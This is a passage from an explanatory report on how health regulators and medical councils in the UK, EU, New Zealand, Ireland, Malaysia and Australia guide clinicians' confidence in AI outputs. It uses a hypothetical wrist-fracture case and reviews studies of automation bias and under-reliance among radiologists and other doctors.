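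Health Education England suggested that guidance for a clinical task, rather than for a single product, might become more suitable as competing products appeared. A guideline on finding fractures, for example, could cover every product for that task and set out when to use them, who should read the image and what to do when the reader and the software disagree. It would be less precise than guidance on one product, because fracture detectors can differ in their error rates and in the kinds of fracture they miss.

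NICE has since published guidance that combines the two approaches. *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (January 2025) assessed several products for the same task. It said the NHS could use four of them (BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert) to help healthcare professionals find fractures while hospitals collected more evidence. This was an early value assessment, a faster process NICE uses for promising technologies with incomplete evidence.

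In its 2025 early value assessment of software for suspected skin cancer, NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM, which assesses images of skin lesions, for patients whom GPs had already referred urgently. It limited a competing product, Moleanalyzer pro, to research. NICE also wanted more evidence on how accurate the software was for people with black or brown skin.

A regulator writing for all doctors and all software couldn't include details like these. A dermatologist who reads "understand the tool's limitations" has to find out what they are, but NICE can tell her that the evidence is limited for some of her patients. She can also see which point in a patient's care NICE assessed. This matters because a positive result is less likely to be right in a GP's surgery, where skin cancer is rarer.

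Guidance on a specific product applies only to the version NICE assessed. If the company releases a new version, the error rate may change before NICE can review it. The guidance also can't show how well the software works with a particular hospital's equipment, so each hospital still needs to validate the software locally.

### The EU's rules on training and oversight

The EU AI Act is law, so companies and hospitals must follow it. Two of its articles deal with the people who use AI. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The article's original version, which took effect on 2 February 2025, required companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. These measures had to take account of the staff's knowledge and experience, and of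 the setting in which they would use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy training.

Neither wording includes a test of whether training works. A hospital could give every nurse an hour-long course on how AI is built without teaching them when to doubt a deterioration score.

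Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that triages emergency patients. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it when necessary. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

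Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly than most legal texts, but it is an incomplete guide to appropriate confidence. It does not mention under-reliance, and it sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong outputs. A manufacturer might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual, and a radiologist could read that warning and still accept a wrong result at the end of a long shift.

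The main duties in Article 14 fall on the manufacturer. Under Article 26, a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses a high-risk system professionally, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer will usually be a hospital, but the Act's definition also covers individuals, so a doctor who runs her own practice could have legal duties of her own.

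None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the *National Law Review*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. Which devices count as high-risk is still in dispute. Arnold & Porter reports that when the European Commission consulted on guidelines for classifying them, the industry body MedTech Europe warned of legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules.

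### The UK's National Commission

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the MHRA acknowledges that the rules for medical devices weren't designed for modern AI. In September 2025 it set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body with no statutory powers. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

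The Commission consulted far more widely than the Medical Council of New Zealand. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Its sources included polling, a call for evidence, evidence reviews by the Health Foundation (a research charity) and workshops with 78 members of the public. Workshop participants treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI, and accuracy as the top priority. These findings are good evidence of what the public wants, but polls and workshops can't show whether a doctor who oversees software catches its errors.

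Professionals and organisations were more concerned with how oversight would work. Respondents to the call for evidence wanted continuing training and tools that were easier to understand, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). They also described problems with reporting incidents, including staff not knowing about existing routes such as the Yellow Card scheme, which people use to tell the MHRA about suspected problems with medicines and devices. If staff don't report an AI tool's mistakes, their colleagues are less likely to learn when to doubt it.

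Several recommendations could affect clinicians' confidence in AI outputs:

- **Human factors.** The MHRA should advise manufacturers on how to take account of users' behaviour when they develop, design and test software. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, from the body that investigates patient safety in England, welcomed this proposal.
- **Training.** Under Recommendation 33, healthcare providers should make sure that staff are well equipped to use AI. Recommendation 30 calls on the UK's health departments to define good practice in preparing organisations for AI, and to set up a national system for learning from experience, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.
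- **Information for users.** Manufacturers may have to provide model cards, which set out essential facts about a model and its limitations, and "dynamic labelling", as Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains.
- **Monitoring.** The MHRA should require manufacturers to monitor AI devices throughout their working life, since performance can change after approval.

When the recommendations came out, Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, called for honesty about uncertainty in AI systems so that patients and clinicians can judge when outputs apply and when to question them. His view is close to Health Education England's idea of appropriate confidence. Monitoring could supply some of the figures needed for these judgements, if clinicians get to see them.

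Other recommendations could leave clinicians with more to judge for themselves. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the technology industry's trade body techUK, reports that the Commission wants clearer rules on when certain low-risk decision-support tools are not medical devices. Two-thirds of industry respondents to the call for evidence had complained that the current rules restrict innovation. Lighter rules may be sensible for low-risk tools, but clinicians would no longer have the MHRA's requirements as assurance that those tools work. The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, in which hospitals would use new models under close supervision before the MHRA fully authorised them. Clinicians in those hospitals would need to know that the evidence was still incomplete.

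Accepting the recommendations did not change the law, and most of the detail is still to come. The MHRA has promised a full implementation plan, with responsibilities and deadlines, by spring 2027, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's summary from November. A board of regulators, health bodies and research organisations will meet quarterly to oversee the work. The health department and NHS England will develop an "AI Readiness Toolbox" to help organisations prepare, and professional regulators, education bodies and healthcare organisations will work together on training.

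The MHRA also plans guidance on human factors and transparency, most of which it expects to work on during 2027. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of the UK's health professions, has been bringing those regulators together to discuss AI (*PSA welcomes National AI Commission report*, 2026). If the regulators agree to change the standards for doctors or nurses, the change would reach individual clinicians more directly than the MHRA's guidance to manufacturers.

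## What the guidance asks of a clinician, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a man comes to an emergency department at night after falling on his outstretched hand. It hurts when the doctor presses on his scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist near the base of the thumb. She orders an X-ray, and the hospital's fracture-detection software reports no fracture. A fresh scaphoid break can be invisible on an X-ray, so the bone could be broken even if the software read the image correctly. Without treatment, a break may heal badly. The doctor can send him home, or splint the wrist and arrange another scan.

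A clinician's duties depend on where they work. In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* explains how doctors' existing standards apply to AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand published its guidance in March 2026. The Irish Medical Council issued a position statement in October 2025, which The Irish Times' *AI use by doctors brings ‘significant’ challenges, says Medical Council* (2025) quotes at length. Malaysian doctors have the Malaysian Medical Council's *Guideline on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2025).

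Australia has two main texts. Ahpra, the body that registers clinicians, publishes *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency that sets standards for health services, publishes the *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025). The two texts differ in legal force, but both describe what a clinician should do.

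| Text | Before use | The output | The patient | The record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council | Work within your competence | Use professional judgement | Discuss the technology, its uncertainties and the alternatives | No separate rule for AI |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | Know that it is AI, and its purpose and limits | Check accuracy and fit, as far as reasonably practicable | Inform; get consent if AI has a significant role | Note AI's influence; give reasons for some departures |
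| Irish Medical Council, in The Irish Times | Have confidence in the tool's standard | Scrutinise and interpret it | Inform, in detail that depends on the use | Keep full and accurate records |
| Malaysian Medical Council | Apply five criteria; seek training | Evaluate it against your own assessment | Inform, and disclose disagreement with the AI | No separate rule for AI |
| Ahpra | Read the product information | Apply human judgement | Inform; get consent if the tool needs personal data | Ideally note the patient's response on consent |
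| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Review the evidence; use authorised tools | Always review; investigate contradictions | Follow the organisation's procedure | Label records that AI helped create |

### Before the doctor uses the tool

Under the Medical Council of New Zealand's guidance, a doctor should know whether her digital tools involve AI. This includes AI built into medical devices and existing technology, which can be hard to notice. For example, a hospital might add fracture detection to the program she already uses to view X-rays. She doesn't have to be an AI expert, but she should understand in general terms what the tool is for and what it does badly. She must also be satisfied that using it is clinically justified, safe and suitable for the patient.

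Ahpra says more specifically that the doctor should at least review the product information, including how the developer trained and tested the tool on different populations, its intended use, and the clinical contexts where clinicians should not use it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), which covers the interpretation of medical images, adds the body part, the imaging equipment and the "intended user". If the manufacturer designed the software for radiologists, an emergency doctor who relies on it alone at night is using it in a way that wasn't intended. If the developer tested it mainly on hips and ankles, it may be much less accurate on a small wrist bone.

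The General Medical Council recognises that many doctors play no part in developing or buying AI tools. It expects the people who created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. The General Pharmaceutical Council regulates pharmacies as well as pharmacists in Britain, so it can place duties on the business too. According to Pharmacy Business' *Pharmacists should use professional judgement while using AI*, pharmacy owners must carry out due diligence on AI tools and demonstrate it during inspections.

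In Malaysia, doctors should use only tools that meet a standard of "reasonable confidence". The Malaysian Medical Council lists five criteria, and a tool has to meet all of them:

- **Trustworthiness.** The tool follows standards and best practice, and the way doctors use it fits clinical guidelines.
- **Appropriateness.** It does not contradict strong clinical evidence, and doctors do not use it in situations where its use has not gained acceptance.
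- **Transparency.** It can explain how it makes decisions and why it reached a specific result.
- **Conformity to standards.** Someone has assessed and validated it, and it complies with regulations.
- **Liability.** The user is clear about who is liable.

The Malaysian Medical Council credits these criteria to Health Education England's 2022 report but uses them differently. Health Education England treated a conflict with strong clinical evidence as a reason for low confidence in one output, even from a good tool, while the Malaysian council counts it against the tool itself. The doctor could find that her fracture software meets all five criteria and still not know how far to trust its "no fracture" result for this patient.

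The transparency criterion is also hard to meet. A strict reading could exclude much image-reading software, because clinicians may struggle to understand how such tools reach a particular result, as the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care accepts.

### When the software and the examination disagree

All these bodies leave the decision with the doctor. The Irish statement makes her own critical thinking, reasoning and judgement "the final authority". In the United States, the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, said in a 2024 policy paper that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making, according to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024). The Malaysian Medical Council wants doctors to be able to overrule an AI's decision confidently, and to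 complete the task themselves if the AI fails. The doctor is therefore free in any of these countries to splint the wrist, or to send the man home if she has thought about it.

Under the *AI Clinical Use Guide*, a clinician should "investigate further" if an output contradicts clinical intuition. Here the doctor could examine the wrist again, study the X-ray herself, ask a radiologist, or arrange magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can show breaks that X-rays miss.

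The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a clinician acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the AI missed something. Sending the man home untreated because the software found nothing would be an error of omission. This kind may be harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts her to think again.

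### Telling the patient

Ahpra expects practitioners to tell patients about their use of AI, with the level of detail depending on the tool. They needn't explain the technicalities of software that helps interpret images, but they should explain more about a tool that records the consultation, because it collects personal information. The Irish Medical Council gives the same two examples in almost the same words, more than a year after Ahpra last reviewed its page.

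In New Zealand, doctors can disclose low-risk AI with a simple statement, but they must explicitly tell patients about high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions. The Medical Council of New Zealand doesn't define either category. When AI's role in diagnosis is significant enough to require consent, doctors should also explain how refusing would affect the patient's care.

The software's role depends on what the doctor does with its result. The role is decisive if she sends the man home because of the result, but small if she disregards it and orders an MRI scan. But she would need his consent before the software reads the X-ray, when she can't yet know which will happen. A cautious hospital would probably ask every patient for consent.

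The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care lets organisations disclose their use of AI through waiting-room posters, registration forms or the booking process. This is practical when software reads every X-ray automatically, though a patient in pain may not read the posters. Clinicians should also give patients a chance to discuss the AI and the alternatives to it.

The Malaysian Medical Council says that a doctor whose view differs from the AI's should tell the patient whenever possible, and that the patient has the ultimate authority to decide. She would tell the man that the software found no fracture, that her examination suggests one, and that she recommends a splint and another scan. This is honest and respects his choice, but to choose well he also needs to know how far to trust each opinion, and the doctor may be unable to tell him.

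### Records and incident reports

Suppose the doctor splints the wrist, and an MRI scan a week later shows a fracture. In New Zealand, the splint and second scan are probably significant enough that she should already have recorded why she went against the software. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care tells clinicians to label records that AI helped create and to record how they responded to any alert. According to the Irish statement, good records provide "important evidence of sound clinical judgment and accountability".

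Records written to justify a decision are less useful for learning about the tool. To find out how often the tool misses scaphoid fractures, a hospital would need its output, the doctor's own judgement and the final diagnosis for every patient, including those where the doctor and the tool agreed. The fuller records that New Zealand's draft required would have supplied part of this information, but they would have taken considerably more typing.

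The MRI report also has to reach someone who will act on it. The Medical Council of New Zealand's draft excluded AI that manages inboxes as administrative, but the final version covers AI that manages clinical inboxes, because these can contain test results. If such a tool filed the man's report as routine, it might be days before anyone saw the fracture.

It is less clear whether the doctor must report the software's mistake, because she caught it. Doctors in the UK must report incidents involving medical devices, including software, that put someone's safety at risk or "have the potential to do so". A missed fracture plausibly meets that definition, since a colleague might have believed the result. The Malaysian Medical Council requires doctors to promptly report "untoward complications" to the developer and the regulators, but this patient had no complication. Australian clinicians should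 report near misses, following their organisation's requirements. New Zealand's 14 points don't include a duty to report a tool's errors.

Even a doctor who wants to report a fault may be unsure whether there was one. Software with 90% sensitivity for fractures misses one in ten when it is working normally. A single miss is weak evidence of a fault, but several in a month might mean that an update has changed the software. The *AI Clinical Use Guide* warns that such updates may not be obvious, and asks clinicians to contribute to meetings where staff discuss a tool's performance.

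### Tools the employer has not approved

Now suppose the hospital has no fracture software, so the doctor photographs the X-ray and asks a general chatbot on her phone. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care rules this out, because it says clinicians should use only tools that their organisation has authorised or supplied. It also notes that publicly available tools may not have been designed for health care. A general chatbot would probably fail Malaysia's requirement for validation.

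New Zealand's guidance requires a doctor who uses an unapproved tool to take "reasonable steps", but doesn't list any. The Medical Council of New Zealand's draft was more specific. It allowed her to use a tool only if she knew that it was subject to appropriate clinical oversight, and it required regular audits of the tool for accuracy, bias and fitness for purpose. One way to meet these conditions was to check that her employer had assessed the tool. A doctor following the final version might read the company's claims or look for a published test, but neither is likely to show how the chatbot performs on wrists.

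The General Medical Council's page has no rule on unapproved tools. The Council tells doctors to raise concerns about technology they are "being asked to use", which fits software that a hospital has bought but not a chatbot that nobody asked this doctor to use.

The rules on privacy are much more definite. The Malaysian Medical Council forbids doctors from sharing patient data on any AI system without consent, and both Ahpra and the Irish Medical Council warn that personal information entered into public generative AI enters the public domain. The doctor could reduce the privacy risk by cropping the patient's name from the photograph, but that would not help her judge whether the chatbot's answer was right.

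In a survey by the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland and the consultancy EY, 58% of physicians in Ireland said they used AI (EY, 2026). They mainly used generative tools, and some used AI for clinical reasoning. The Irish Medical Council's requirement that doctors have confidence in a tool's standard therefore applies to many products that no hospital has examined.

An employer can also approve a tool that no device regulator has approved. The MHRA (2026) confirmed in July that note-taking tools are not medical devices if their only purpose is to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for review. Clinicians are still responsible for checking what these tools produce. If a tool left out the tenderness over the man's scaphoid, the next doctor to open his notes would see only a clear X-ray.

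### How much weight the wording gives the output

To judge how far to trust "no fracture", the doctor needs to know how often the software misses this kind of fracture. Suppose that after examining the man she puts the chance of a fracture at 30%. A negative result multiplies the odds of a fracture by the tool's miss rate divided by its specificity. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the multiplier is 10/90 and the chance drops to about 5%. If the tool finds only 60% of scaphoid fractures, with the same specificity, the multiplier is 40/90 and the chance is still about 16%. She might reasonably want another scan in either case, but the output deserves far more weight in the first.

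Some of the regulators' clauses help her find such figures, or at least recognise when to discount a result. She might find the tool's sensitivity by following Ahpra's instruction to read the product information. If the manufacturer never intended the tool for wrists, she would give the output little weight under the Australian imaging scenario's advice on target anatomy.

Other clauses mainly establish who decides. Ahpra's "apply human judgment", the Irish duty to "scrutinise and interpret" and the Malaysian duty to evaluate recommendations carefully would all allow the clinician to accept or reject the output. If the findings were reversed, so that her examination was normal and the software marked a fracture, she could use her final authority to dismiss the mark as a false alarm and miss a real break. A clause that would have protected the first patient from over-reliance on the software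 would therefore leave this one exposed to under-reliance.

"Investigate further" works better because it applies in both situations. She still doesn't know how much to believe the software, but she has to look into the disagreement instead of settling it by instinct. However, the instruction only helps when she and the software disagree. If she had examined the wrist in a hurry and noticed no tenderness, the software's "no fracture" would have matched her impression. She would then have had only the general duty to review every output, and the agreement would have made that review feel less necessary.

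### Checking "as far as is reasonably practicable"

Doctors in New Zealand have a duty to check the accuracy of any output "as far as is reasonably practicable", but they must work out for themselves how to check it. A doctor can compare a consultation summary with what she remembers, or look at an X-ray to check a mark the software has made on it. If a risk score gives a patient a 12% chance of deteriorating overnight, she has nothing to compare it with. She can check that the software used the right patient's blood results, but the patient's condition in the morning won't show whether 12% was correct.

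In the fracture case, checking the X-ray again could mislead the clinician. If the break is invisible on the image, she may study it carefully and still agree with the software. The Medical Council of New Zealand also tells doctors to confirm that an output is appropriate for the individual patient. This instruction is more useful here because it leads her to reconsider the tender wrist, which the software had no information about.

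The Council doesn't define "reasonably practicable". In workplace safety law, the phrase means weighing a risk against the trouble of reducing it. Applied to AI, this would mean checking harder when an error is more likely or would do more harm. The tender wrist would justify a second scan, while an X-ray of a bruised toe might justify only a glance. But to decide which outputs to check, the doctor has to estimate which are likely to be wrong. That requires appropriate confidence, and the rule doesn't include a way to acquire it.

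### Whether a doctor can check every output

Critics doubt that people can do this work reliably. In a 2024 *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter warned against depending on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe and suggested design strategies to support that vigilance. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) explains that when a system is rarely wrong, people monitor it less closely over time and miss the few errors it makes.

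Checking also takes time. Suppose the fracture software saves the doctor two minutes per X-ray because she no longer studies each image closely. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can save that time only by skipping the check. AHRQ notes that organisations often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may review outputs less carefully to get that benefit. A commentary on note-taking tools in Medical Economics (2026) argues that catching a rare, serious error among notes that all look fine may be harder than typing the notes.

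Other critics object that the duty is unfair to doctors. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden "immense, almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that human review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and may be liable if the tool proves right. Like New Zealand's rule on records, the extra paperwork and possible liability give her a reason to follow the tool even when she doubts it.

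The broadest version of this criticism comes from outside medicine. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policy documents and manuals on algorithms in government, such as the risk scores judges use to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and Green concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. He argued that requiring oversight can do harm, because it gives agencies a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and lets them blame front-line staff for the results.

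Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify doing so, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public review and approval. A hospital that adopted this approach would have to show that its emergency doctors catch fractures the software misses before it relied on them to do so. Green's conclusions may not carry over fully to medicine, where a doctor can often examine the patient again or order another test. But New Zealand's guidance has the gap he describes, because it cites no research on whether doctors catch errors.

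The legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes a more modest change, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited roles and support them with training and continued monitoring. For the fracture software, a hospital could require a splint and a second scan for every patient with a tender scaphoid, whatever the software reports. The doctor would then no longer have to decide how far to trust "no fracture" in these patients. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision.

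An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 goes further, arguing that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, people who step in to correct it are likely to make its performance worse, as Medical Economics reports. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. In the fracture case, the software may well read X-rays better than the doctor does, but she has pressed on the wrist and so has evidence that the software lacks. The essay's argument is stronger where the human has no such evidence.

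### Why regulators keep the wording general

Regulators can reply that they write for every doctor and every tool. A rule precise enough for fracture-detection software would make little sense for a chatbot. The General Medical Council describes its guidance as a high-level framework that doctors can apply in different settings, now and as technology develops, and says it can't tell them what to do in individual situations. *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2024), from the College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia (CPSBC), allows doctors "reasonable discretion" in applying its advice.

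Even general guidance takes effort to keep current. The Malaysian Medical Council promises to review its guideline annually until 2026 and every two years after that, but a note at the end of the guideline sets the next review for five years' time "or earlier as necessary".

The reply is a good reason to leave error rates to manufacturers and bodies such as NICE, but a weaker one for omitting instructions on what to do when a doctor and a tool disagree. The instruction to "investigate further" applies to X-rays, risk scores and chatbots, and will still make sense when the products change. A regulator could also tell doctors to form their own view of the patient before accepting a negative result, or to look up how often a tool misses the condition they suspect.

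Some guidance also pairs general principles with detailed examples. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care wrote its imaging scenario to accompany the *AI Clinical Use Guide*, and Ahpra has published case studies on newer generative tools and plans more on other kinds of AI.

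## How clinicians respond to correct and incorrect AI advice

General instructions might be enough if clinicians already judged AI outputs well. AHRQ expects clinicians to develop "a calibrated level of trust" in new tools, but accepts that they may receive minimal explanation or training. Researchers have tested clinicians' judgement by giving them advice that came from AI, or that they believed did, and comparing their decisions with the right answers. Clinicians often followed wrong advice, and in other experiments they gained little from advice that was usually better than their own judgement.

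### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists thought came from a new AI system, though the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

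| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong AI suggestions better than less experienced radiologists but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with them. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it's unclear how many of these mistakes they would have made without AI.

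A newer experiment at the University of Nottingham did include unaided readings and used a commercial AI product. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers first judged the mammograms alone and then judged them with the AI six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Many of the readers therefore missed cancers with the AI that they had found without it.

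Eye tracking suggested that the readers also looked at these cases slightly less closely with the AI. They fixed their gaze on part of the image 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, and their fixations were a little shorter with it. These differences are small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so the readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them.

The Nottingham readers did much better when the AI marked something harmless. On those mammograms, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. The software displayed any mark with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on their own, but only two did so with the AI. Practice may also have helped, because the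 readers always worked unaided first.

Clinicians can over-rely on human advice as well as AI advice. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays with short case histories. Each doctor received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

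The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. This is another example of doctors' opinions of AI being a poor guide to how they use it. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its supposed source. Of the two cases where they received inaccurate advice, about 28% of the radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, about 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

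Both groups of doctors were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, so a doctor's own doubt could be a useful signal to check again. But it didn't stop many of them from following the wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues suspect that seeing a diagnosis first led doctors to look for evidence that supported it. If so, it might help for doctors to assess the case before seeing the advice.

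### When the advice is right

In the largest experiment on under-reliance, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. For each medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

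The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so most would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions. Seeing those predictions moved participants' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

Unfamiliarity with the AI or hostility towards it probably doesn't explain this result. The participants had read about the AI's performance, studied 50 example cases with its output and passed a comprehension test. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

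Cardiologists in a 2026 experiment also changed their pattern of reporting little when they had accurate software, particularly the most experienced. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the software identified every severe case of this dangerous heart valve narrowing from measurements alone, while cardiologists working without it misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. They worked faster with the software and agreed with each other more often. The study used a selected group of patients, so the 20.6% isn't an estimate of how often cardiologists miss the condition in ordinary work.

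The evidence on language models is more mixed. In a trial in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

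This looks like under-reliance, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. Some doctors may have rejected good suggestions, and others may have asked GPT-4 questions that never produced the suggestions it gave the researchers. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have improved the doctors' results. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model may do more thoroughly than a doctor with an hour for six cases.

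A second trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), removed some of this uncertainty by showing doctors a prepared answer. Fifty doctors watched a video of an actor describing chest symptoms and studied a heart tracing. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after consulting GPT-4. For the first two questions they saw a fixed GPT-4 response, and for the other two they could ask it anything. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man in the video, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

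Most of the improvement came on questions where the doctors had initially done poorly. Only 12% first chose the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department with a full dose of aspirin, while 62% wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days. Doctors evidently will change their minds in response to a language model's advice, at least when it is right. But the trial covered a single case and had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone. GPT-4 also received a written summary that identified a subtle change in the heart tracing, which the doctors had to spot for themselves.

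When the trial's researchers put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. The stress test was the doctors' most common wrong answer, so ChatGPT could then have confirmed a doctor's mistake.

GPT-4 also helped in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, where 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources, but no higher than GPT-4 alone. Doctors may find it easier to use a language model's suggestions about treatment than its diagnoses, but the two trials used different cases and scoring systems.

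Unlike these three trials, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues deliberately gave doctors wrong advice, and found that it lowered their diagnostic accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that language models cause more automation bias than other tools because they sound so confident, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

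### Why good advice can make a reader worse

Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions had almost no average effect on radiologists' performance because they improved it in some cases and worsened it in others. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better when they had been unsure before seeing the prediction, but worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent. A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment should never expect to do worse than without the AI.

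To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their estimates. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after seeing the AI = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The weight the radiologist gives the AI is b, and the weight she gives her own judgement is d. If both are 1, she gives each full weight. If b is below 1, she gives the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. The likelihood ratio must also account for the overlap between the AI's reading of the X-ray and her own.

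The best-fitting version had a d of 0.88, a lower b and a likelihood ratio that did not account for the overlap. When the AI agrees with the radiologist, underweighting the AI and double-counting shared evidence have opposite effects, but they don't reliably cancel out.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of disease (odds of 1), and the AI flags the image. Taken alone, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If it mostly reflects a shadow she has already noticed, the correct ratio might be only 1.5, which would raise the chance to 60%. She ignores the overlap and uses 9, but she gives the AI half the proper weight (b = 0.5), so she multiplies her odds by only 3, the square root of 9. Her estimate rises to 75%, which is still too high.

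In another case, the AI has detected something she overlooked, so its evidence doesn't overlap with hers and the correct ratio is 9. The chance of disease is now 90%, but she again estimates 75%. The same habit that made her rely on the AI too much in the earlier case makes her rely on it too little here.

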